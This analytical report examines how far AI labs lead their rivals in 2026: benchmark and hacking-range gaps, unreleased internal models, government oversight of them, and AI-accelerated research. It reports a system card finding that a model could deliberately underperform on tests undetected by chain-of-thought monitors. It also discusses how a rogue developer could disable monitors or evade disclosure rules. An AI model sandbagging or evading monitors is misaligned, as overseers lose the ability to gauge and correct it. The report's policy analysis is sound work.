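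The makeup of the Artificial Analysis index is part of the explanation. By scaling01's count, tests of AI agents and short programming problems make up 58% of it, and it does not account for how hard each test is. scaling01 considers it a good measure of everyday usefulness but a poor measure of general ability. A government that wanted an assistant for routine programming might reasonably prefer this index, but one that needed to find previously unknown flaws should not.

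Kimi-K3 intensified the dispute in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of building web pages, and that American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. But scaling01's preliminary ECI score for the model was 155.5, which would place it about level with Google's and Meta's best models of June and nearly six points below GPT-5.5 Pro. The lead had vanished in web design and some other programming, but not in general ability.

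*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case that the gap is shrinking. The researchers divide recent history into eras, choose benchmarks that defined each one, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the era's first closed model. Open models took eight and a half months to match o1-preview, which began the era of models that reason at length before answering. In the agent era that followed, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. They conclude that the time halves with each era.

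Three eras are weak evidence for a halving rule, especially when the same people chose both the boundaries and the tests. The six-month result for GLM-5.2 is also well above the four and a quarter months that halving eight and a half would give. Cloutier and colleagues admit that public benchmarks are easy to train for. They also admit that they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi-K3 scores higher on their tests.

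It is unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The LessWrong study finds that it was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since, on both private and public tests, while yaroslavvb finds that it has shrunk since December 2024. Both could be right if open-weight developers have been improving fastest at what public tests measure. Whether AI that automates AI research would widen the gap is a separate question.

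### Hacking skills

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking skills with narrow tasks, such as analysing an unfamiliar program or breaking a weak cipher. It also has them carry out a full attack, without help, on a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network with deliberate weaknesses.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind. On 70 narrow tasks with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests of models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. An earlier AISI report used other organisations' data on general ability and gave a range of four to eight months.

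Open-weight models did worse on the cyber ranges. The main range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best model at hacking even in its own time. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges and couldn't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

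The closed models' results came from the same range. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days later, on 23 April.

| Model | AISI's result published | Full attacks completed | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30 April 2026 | 2 of 10 | Not reported here |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not reported here |
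| GPT-5.5, later test | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not reported here |
| Kimi-K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, and a second company's model finished it within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. On AISI's expert-level narrow tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts that sceptics used this parity to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated its claims.

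Ten runs can't show whether two models are equal. A model that succeeds 30% of the time will succeed at most twice in about 38% of such tests, so 2 of 10 and 3 of 10 are practically the same result. It would succeed six or more times in only about 5% of tests, so six successes are harder to attribute to luck. AISI noted that the newer version of Mythos Preview was an improvement on the earlier one, not a new release. The newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", that no model had finished before. OpenAI had matched the April version of Mythos Preview in about three weeks, but by May Mythos Preview had improved.

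AISI warned that its four-to-seven-month figure did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The open-weight model Kimi-K3 finished the range once in ten attempts, 100 days after Mythos Preview's launch. By that milestone alone, open-weight models would be a little over three months behind. But Kimi-K3 averaged 17 steps, still below the 22 that Mythos Preview had reached in April. By July the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable finished the range in six and seven runs out of ten, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

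The two institutes also tested whether models could turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack. The strongest American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 of 41 cases on average. Kimi-K3 did so in none. It still scored 32% overall, against 24% for GLM-5.2, because the score gives credit for partial progress, so the average scores alone don't show that it failed at the step that matters most to an attacker. The American models had their safeguards switched off for these tests. A government would need the developer's consent to use them in that state, whereas it could remove an open-weight model's safeguards itself.

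### What the measurements leave out

All of these gaps compare single copies of models and don't account for how many copies each side has the chips to run. scaling01 makes this point about a conflict between the United States and China, in which it would matter whether a country had a million of Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips or only the older, slower Hopper ones. The ECI also doesn't measure how much computation a model needs to reach an answer, which could differ greatly between two models with the same score.

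Open-weight models have a price advantage in small-scale work. At advertised prices, one full-length attempt at AISI's range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A government could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude, which would help it check a lot of ordinary software quickly. More attempts wouldn't help with a step that DeepSeek's model fails every time, and low prices are little use once a crisis has made chips scarce.

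The cyber ranges are also easier than a real attack because they have no defenders who respond, no active security software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI's tests measure attack, while a state would mostly be defending. A model that is good at finding flaws should help its owner fix them, but none of these results measures how well a model protects a working government network while a stronger model attacks it.

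The published comparisons don't test other relevant skills, such as persuasion and strategic planning. The 17 benchmarks in the LessWrong study cover mathematics, science, programming, reasoning and long documents. CAISI's five fields are similar, with hacking added. A trailing developer could match the leader on all of these tests but be a year behind at persuading soldiers to stay in their barracks, or at noticing a secret loyalty in another company's model, and none of the published gaps would show it.

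## What unreleased models add to the gap

All the gaps measured so far are between models that outsiders could test. A company may use a stronger model for weeks or months before anyone else can measure it, so public scores can understate its advantage. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its estimate of the open-weight lag may be too low. A lab may hold back its strongest model because it seems dangerous or because secrecy helps the business. The ECI covers only models with enough public benchmark results. For example, Epoch AI's data lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased, with no score.

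A released model can also be weaker than the version its developer keeps. *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable, the general version, has safeguards that block or limit its work in areas such as hacking and biology. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos. The two score almost the same on a test of scientific research, 75.3% and 74.6%. For hacking, Anthropic publishes only the Mythos scores, so a competitor that tested Fable would probably underestimate what Anthropic's own staff could do with the model.

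### From first internal use to release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives the clearest dates for any recent model. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be unusually strong, so Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage internal systems before giving staff an early version on 24 February. On 7 April, 42 days later, Anthropic announced the model and gave its Project Glasswing partners access. It never released Mythos Preview to the public, and ordinary customers first got a model of that class on 9 June, when Anthropic launched Fable 5.

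OpenAI has been less precise about GPT-6 Astra, writing that it had rolled the model out internally "weeks before launch". The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra* says that by 1 August an internal version had solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly shown Astra to politicians and regulators in Washington that week. OpenAI launched the model on 3 September, first for organisations in its Daybreak cybersecurity programme and then, "in the coming days", for paying users and developers, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. Some of that wait was unusual, as a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release had slipped by several weeks because OpenAI paused work after the Hugging Face attack and then took extra time over safety.

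OpenAI already had a stronger internal model. On 1 September it heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize, and it set the model to work on all the open ones. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, they had an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for smoothly flowing fluids can break down. These dates come from OpenAI's own account. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, quotes that account and also covers a dispute about the result. *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (ETV Bharat, 2026) links the same unnamed model to the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published in October.

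| Model | First known internal use | Announcement | Restricted access | General access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April | 7 April, chosen partners | Never (Fable 5, a later model with safeguards, on 9 June) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Start unknown; in use by 1 August | 1 August | 3 September, Daybreak organisations | Promised within days of 3 September; exact date unknown |
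| OpenAI's unnamed mathematics model | Start unknown; in use by early September | 8 September | None known | None known |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | Never launched | None known | OpenAI postponed it, then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to give itself more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). The press reported the decision in late September, so the model existed at least seven weeks before customers received its successor.

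On the day Astra reached its first customers, OpenAI's agents were already using a better model to work on a problem that had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI described this model's performance as a "step change". A month earlier, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had said that the company had tried and failed to solve the Millennium problems, but that it had not used much computation on each. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a bigger effort.

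Mathematical proofs are good evidence that a hidden model is strong, because a computer can check them. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language designed for such checks. But proofs don't measure a model's ability to hack or persuade, and OpenAI chose which results to publish. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the published results fall into 372 families. In May, it had also used an unreleased model to disprove an 80-year-old conjecture about distances between points, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its new 'Astra' AI model made breakthroughs* (2026). Outsiders know about all these models because OpenAI wanted credit for the mathematics, whereas a rogue developer would have no reason to publicize its models.

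### Rivals have hidden models too

A hidden lead matters only if competitors hold nothing equivalent. If every lab kept its models back for the same length of time, public release dates would give the right gap between labs. More generally:

**lead inside the labs = lead in public + leader's delay − rival's delay**

In spring 2026, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 just 16 days after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview, and the two models performed about equally well on AISI's hacking tests. Anthropic had already used its model for 42 days when its partners got it, so its lead in internal use was 42 + 16 = 58 days, minus however long OpenAI had used GPT-5.5 before releasing it. If OpenAI released GPT-5.5 as soon as it worked, Anthropic led by 58 days. If OpenAI waited 42 days, Anthropic led by 16 days, and if it waited 70 days, OpenAI was ahead by 12 days. This calculation treats February's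 early version of Mythos Preview as equal to April's, which probably overstates Anthropic's lead. Without OpenAI's internal dates, outsiders can't tell which case is correct.

A state that relies on open-weight models gets no benefit from the follower's delay, because it can't run a model until the developer publishes the weights. The leader's whole delay therefore adds to the gap. With a delay of six weeks, like Anthropic's, Epoch AI's gap of four to six months becomes roughly five and a half to seven and a half, and CAISI's gap of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro becomes nine and a half. At the recent pace of progress, six weeks adds less than two points on the ECI, which is within the index's margin of error. At the pace Forethought thinks possible during a software intelligence explosion, six weeks would equal about a year of ordinary progress.

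The dispute over the Navier–Stokes result shows how far people outside OpenAI could get with released models. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent almost a year on related work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They relied heavily on Claude and on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and had a breakthrough on 15 August, more than two weeks before OpenAI began its own effort. So they were first, using models that competitors could also buy, but they took far longer than OpenAI's agents. OpenAI also had the advantage of having heard that a solution existed.

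Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the Codex sessions that contained his drafts. By his account, which Willison quotes, OpenAI did not answer that question but told him that the model did not look up user data. Whatever happened in this case, rivals who build with the leader's tools send their work through the leader's servers, where a rogue lab could read it.

By November both companies had unreleased models that alarmed their employees. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources. According to Exame's summary, the companies' next models surpass every released system in mathematics, science and AI research, but became harder to control in internal tests. Options under discussion included keeping future models inside the labs and halting the training of more advanced ones. Alpöge had meanwhile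 presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, developed with help from a research version of Claude. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library said they had verified the proof.

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore each had a model well beyond the public frontier at about the same date. If one of them had gone rogue that month, the other's internal model would probably have been the strongest counterweight, although no shared test shows which was better. Much less is publicly known about other developers. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI between 9 and 18 November, which suggests that Google was keeping up in its public releases. Meta's Muse Spark had helped mathematicians solve five open problems, but they used the ordinary chat window, so this doesn't show what unreleased models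 Meta had.

Safety work currently slows the leaders as well as their customers. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the models it monitors. A rogue leader who switched the monitors off could run up to 20% more copies on the same chips, and could skip the pauses that more cautious rivals still observed.

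### Choosing who can defend themselves first

Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak let selected defenders use a model before the public can. Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. If Anthropic had sold it to everyone in April, attackers and defenders would have started searching for flaws at the same time. Restricting access gave the defenders time to repair their software. Anthropic later extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

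OpenAI followed a similar plan. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a small group of testers would get Astra's advanced hacking abilities first, followed by organisations in a part of the programme called Daybreak Blue. During one test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and OpenAI began reporting them to V8's maintainers. Repairs like these are the best argument for restricted release, because they protect everyone who updates the software, including people who never had access to the model.

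The case against restricted release is that the company decides, without agreed public criteria, which organisations are important enough to protect and which it trusts. OpenAI declined to name the organisations that got Astra early, so a hospital or an election authority could not compare its position with theirs. A government in a country without a frontier lab may have to ask a foreign company for the means to defend its networks. The company also learns which organisations are preparing their defences and how they are doing it.

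Governments can decide who gets access to a model instead of the developer, as the US government did in June 2026. According to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, Anthropic suspended all access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after a government directive, reportedly because Amazon and other companies had warned officials that users could bypass the safeguards. The government then let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group of American organisations. It also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose names OpenAI shared with officials. OpenAI complied but objected that such a process keeps the best tools from "cyber defenders, and global partners who need them" (MacRumors, *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna in Limited Preview*, 2026).

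These interventions show that a government can quickly stop a company from selling a model, at least when the company cooperates. They did not stop Anthropic or OpenAI from using the models internally. Ordering a rogue developer to withdraw a product would mostly take the model away from the developer's customers.

A rogue leader would have little reason to give defenders early access to a model, because they would repair the flaws the leader hoped to exploit and learn how capable the model was. The leader might still run a programme for appearances, perhaps by choosing partners far from the intended targets, supplying a weakened version or keeping the most useful flaws secret. A government therefore can't treat a defender programme as proof of good faith. Government experts or a rival's model would have to search the most sensitive systems for flaws independently.

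### What governments can see before release

Most government testing depends on the developer's consent. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AISI also tests models that companies choose to share. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government organisations, who examined its hacking skills, its potential to help with weapons of mass destruction, its ability to manipulate people and the risk of losing control of it.

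An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to submit their most powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before public release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft were already giving the government early access before the order, but Meta was the only holdout, according to a New York Times report that Engadget cites.

The order is a poor safeguard against secret use because its 30 days count back from a model's release. If the rule had existed in the spring and covered the limited release of Mythos Preview, officials would have received the model on 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's staff did. They would never have received a model that the company did not intend to release, and those models matter most here.

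In April 2025, Forethought complained that no rule obliged companies to disclose the capabilities of internal models. California has since passed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets. The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations. But the Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market, so it is doubtful how far it covers a model that a company only uses itself.

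A company planning a coup could get around SB 53 without much difficulty. The developer writes its own assessment, and the largest fine is $1 million per violation. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also fits a coup badly. It covers incidents such as help with biological weapons, a model that escapes its developer's control, or a cyberattack that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack directed by executives would have human oversight, so it would not fit that last category.

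Testers with full access could still miss a model's real abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection. The monitors read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there. OpenAI did not find that Astra hides its abilities without such prompting. However, a rogue developer could give a model that instruction before handing it to a government laboratory, whose testers might not see its reasoning.

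Employees may be the better source of information about unreleased models. The sources for Mills's story described models that no regulator had required the companies to reveal, and SB 53 protects staff who report serious dangers. This works as long as people do the research, but in Forethought's scenario, the plotters begin by replacing those people with AI. After that, there may be nobody left at the company to call a journalist or an official.

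## Whether followers keep up once AI does AI research

A company that replaced its researchers with AI would have fewer people who could take its methods to a competitor, and its research might become much faster than anyone else's. In the example built on Forethought's 40% estimate, a four-month lead grew to the equivalent of three years of ordinary progress, but only because the leader sped up and the follower did not. By late 2026 research at the leading companies had clearly become faster, but it is less clear that their closest competitors were falling behind.

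### What Anthropic has measured

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does everything without a human. At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, the level Anthropic calls "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

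Anthropic compiled the figures from its own records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate them. The share is also a poor guide to speed. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the steps that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). If AI doubled the speed of the 90% it takes part in, research would go about 1.8 times as fast.

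Anthropic also gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run faster while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic cautions in a footnote against reading the 52-fold figure as a speed-up of real training, because it depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was. The comparisons with earlier models and with the human are more informative.

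Models are worse at choosing what to try. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked several models to suggest the next step. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the human's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better about 20% of the time. Another Claude model judged both tests.

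In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on such answers. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated responses to similar surveys. It also objects that Anthropic overlooked the possibility that research would speed up substantially before AI could do all of it.

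### The dispute over a twofold speed-up

Anthropic's voluntary safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. Under that wording, a single jump would not count, nor would progress from hiring more people or buying more chips. Anthropic also said that the model was still far from able to replace its researchers, and that outside testing supported this conclusion.

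METR then examined the question with unusual access, including scores for unreleased models and interviews with Anthropic's researchers. It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi puts METR's estimate at about 1.9-fold, possibly as high as threefold, and notes that it refers to an internal model stronger than any Anthropic had released. METR's finding concerns a later date and a better model than the September statement, so it doesn't prove that statement wrong.

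A few days after METR published, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again concluded that the model did not double the pace of its research. thezvi calls this indefensible. The estimated speedup was 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 repeated fits were 2 or more. The day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document companies file in the United States before selling shares to the public, to say that it had met the threshold after all, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

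Some of the acceleration may come from more training compute rather than from AI doing research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested that one jump in scores might reflect an unusually large, unsustainable increase in training compute. He judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. *Over eight months of progress in two* also suggested that Mythos Preview might just be a bigger model, and that progress might slow again as compute returned to its trend. Anthropic's later data count against this. After including Mythos 5.2, the company found that a lasting change of slope described its scores better than the single jump it had reported before.

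A twofold speed-up is much smaller than the ninefold one in Forethought's estimate. If the leader moves at twice the recent pace and the follower at the recent pace, the leader gains one month of ordinary progress on the follower every month, and a four-month lead grows to 16 months after a year. But the leader gains nothing on a follower that gets the same speed-up from its own AI.

### When the feedback sustains itself

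Better algorithms produce better models, and better models help to find better algorithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this loop would keep accelerating progress even if a lab added no more people or chips. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*, and it requires that

**return to research × response of research to AI × response of AI to algorithms > 1**

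The return to research measures how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the researchers set this term at 1. The last term measures how much a model improves when its algorithms do, which they estimate at 6.5 using the ECI. The middle term must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point has to make research about 15% more productive.

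There is almost no direct evidence on the middle term, the productivity gain per point, so the researchers make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies could not yet show that AI made engineers faster. If the fourfold productivity gain in Anthropic's poll is real, each of those points raised productivity by about 9%. That is below 15%, and the poll probably exaggerates. The researchers conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be strengthening.

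The conclusion is sensitive to the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate that algorithms across all of model development improve tenfold a year, not threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, which the 9% would already exceed. With an estimate of 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to 18%.

A loop below the threshold also speeds up research. In a simplified version of the model, suppose that a lab's new staff and chips would by themselves improve its algorithms by 10%. With a loop at three-fifths of the threshold, the better models add another 6%, then 3.6%, and so on towards a total of 25%. At four-fifths of the threshold, the total is 50%. A follower with weaker models might have a weaker loop and get much less from the same staff and chips, so the leader could pull away without reaching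 self-sustaining acceleration.

Outsiders may not notice when a lab crosses the threshold at which its AI improvements begin to compound. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a similar model, in which compounding can begin before any acceleration is visible and rapid progress can also occur without compounding. Anthropic's faster pace in 2026 could have occurred with or without compounding.

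Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow abilities whose results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, than across the board. Claimed software flaws are also easy to check, so a lab might gain an enormous advantage in hacking but remain ordinary at persuasion. That would suit a plotter who needed only one ability. The paper also describes "growth spurts" that end when AI has improved the parts of training it is good at and other parts become the bottleneck. For example, code that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. A follower could catch up after such a spurt, although perhaps too late to stop a plotter who had used it.

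Like Anthropic, OpenAI is building this loop. It reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If both labs' loops are similarly strong, the two might stay close together while everyone else falls behind.

### How unequally chips are spread

The number of chips a lab has determines how many AI researchers it can run and how many experiments they can do. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute went into the final training of its products, with the rest going into experiments. A follower with few chips might therefore be able to reproduce a finished model but not run the experiments that lead to the next one.

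OpenAI's finance chief has put its computing capacity at about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. That is roughly a tripling each year, but the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have been taking a growing share of the supply. Some developers have far less computing power than others. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in late 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market. Elon Musk's xAI was already running a cluster of 100,000 unrestricted H100s. DeepSeek owned other chips too, so the true ratio was smaller than the 49 to 1 these numbers imply.

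Yet by June 2026 DeepSeek's best model scored slightly higher on the ECI than xAI's. So far a large advantage in chips hasn't guaranteed a lead, probably because skilled people were scarcer than chips. Once AI does the research, a lab can use its chips to run more AI researchers, so money could buy a lead more directly.

Researchers disagree about how much the need to run experiments limits AI progress. If a lab can't learn faster than its chips can run experiments, smarter AI won't speed up the leader much, but a follower with a tenth of the chips will stay at a disadvantage. If smarter AI can get by with fewer experiments, the first lab to have it could pull away even from a richer competitor.

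### What the public scores would show

If one lab were pulling away, its rivals would take longer and longer to match its models. Suppose two labs start level, and one gains 30 ECI points a year while the other gains 15. The slower lab would match the faster lab's three-month model three months after it came out, and its six-month model six months after it came out.

The record of lead changes contains a hint of this. OpenAI released leading models 84 days apart, in December 2025 and March 2026, and the time competitors needed to match them grew from 56 days to 84. That is an increase of 28 days, and it would have been 84 if OpenAI had been improving twice as fast as its closest competitor. Anthropic then nearly matched April's GPT-5.5 Pro after only 47 days.

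Other rankings also show a close contest. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra equally, at 53, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 48. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used a ranking in which people vote for the better of two answers. Anthropic led it in March with 1,503 points, and OpenAI was fourth with 1,481. A 22-point lead means that people prefer the leader's answer about 53% of the time. But the votes mostly measure how pleasant and useful the answers are, so they may not reflect a lead in research.

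If a lab kept its best models for its own research, its released models might stop improving, and outsiders could easily conclude that it had fallen behind.

### How followers catch up

Followers have relied on several routes, and a leader could close some of them by keeping its methods secret and refusing customers.

| Route | If the leader stops publishing | If the leader also stops selling access |
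|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Closes for the leader's work; other labs may still publish | No further change |
| Staff who move | Stays open | Stays open while people do the research |
| Falling compute cost | Slows, since followers must find more improvements themselves | No further change |
| Distillation | Stays open | Closes, except for outputs that followers have saved |
| Theft | Stays open | Stays open |

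Followers can keep up partly by using methods that the leaders publish, but the leading labs now share much less than they once did. In 2017, Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind all current frontier models, and every competitor could build on it. When METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In the report, Anthropic describes the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. His reasons may be good, but followers have already lost some of their access to the methods that matter most.

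Staff who leave a leading lab can take what they know to its rivals. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Meta hired researchers from several competitors in 2025, the year before it released Muse Spark. California law voids most agreements that would stop people from joining a competitor, although they may not take trade secrets with them. A leader can't stop this movement of knowledge by withdrawing its products, but automation may gradually reduce it. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that over 30,000 AI agents were working at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Agents don't change employers, and a researcher who only supervises them may know less about how the work gets done.

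**Falling compute cost.** Forethought's figure is that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, but estimates vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues collect several. This is what each would mean for a follower who wants to match a model that is four months or two years old:

| Estimated yearly improvement | What it covers | Compute needed after 4 months | Compute needed after 2 years |
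|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (2025) | Early training, small models | 87% | 44% |
| 2.5-fold (2025) | Early training, frontier-sized models | 74% | 16% |
| 3-fold (2024) | Early training | 69% | 11% |
| 3.5-fold (2025) | All of model development | 66% | 8% |
| 10-fold (2026) | All of model development | 46% | 1% |

A follower four months behind would save between an eighth and a little over half of the original cost.

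The difference between small and frontier-sized models is bad for followers with few chips, because it suggests that many improvements help only at large scale. In an extreme illustration from the paper's appendix, capability equals training compute multiplied by either compute or algorithm quality, whichever is smaller. If two labs both have algorithms of quality 100, but one has 100 units of compute and the other has 10, the first reaches a capability of 100 × 100 = 10,000 and the second only 10 × 10 = 100. Ten times the compute makes the first lab's model 100 times as capable, even though both labs know the same methods.

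These estimates describe a field in which many labs made discoveries and often published them. A follower cut off from the leader's discoveries would still benefit from everyone else's, but its costs would fall more slowly, especially if the leader's AI were making most of the discoveries.

A follower can train its model on a stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation, which is cheaper than working out independently how to produce them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek. Both companies benefit commercially if their competitors' success seems to come from copying, and Anthropic also cited its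 findings to argue for controls on chip exports.

Anthropic's count of exchanges doesn't show how many months the followers gained. An experiment that DeepSeek published in 2025 gives some idea of the benefit. It compared two ways of improving a mid-sized model from Alibaba. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers as it practises, brought it to 47% on a mathematics competition. Training on examples from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 brought it to about 73%, not far below R1's own 80%. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, less than a quarter of the number of exchanges that Anthropic says Moonshot AI collected.

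The student in that experiment came close to its teacher but did not overtake it, and the test covered only one skill. Distillation would therefore help a state reach roughly the level of the best model that the rogue lab sells. If the lab did not sell its best models, followers would learn only from the weaker ones. Leading labs also make distillation harder while still selling their models. OpenAI has hidden its models' raw reasoning from customers since 2024, partly for competitive reasons.

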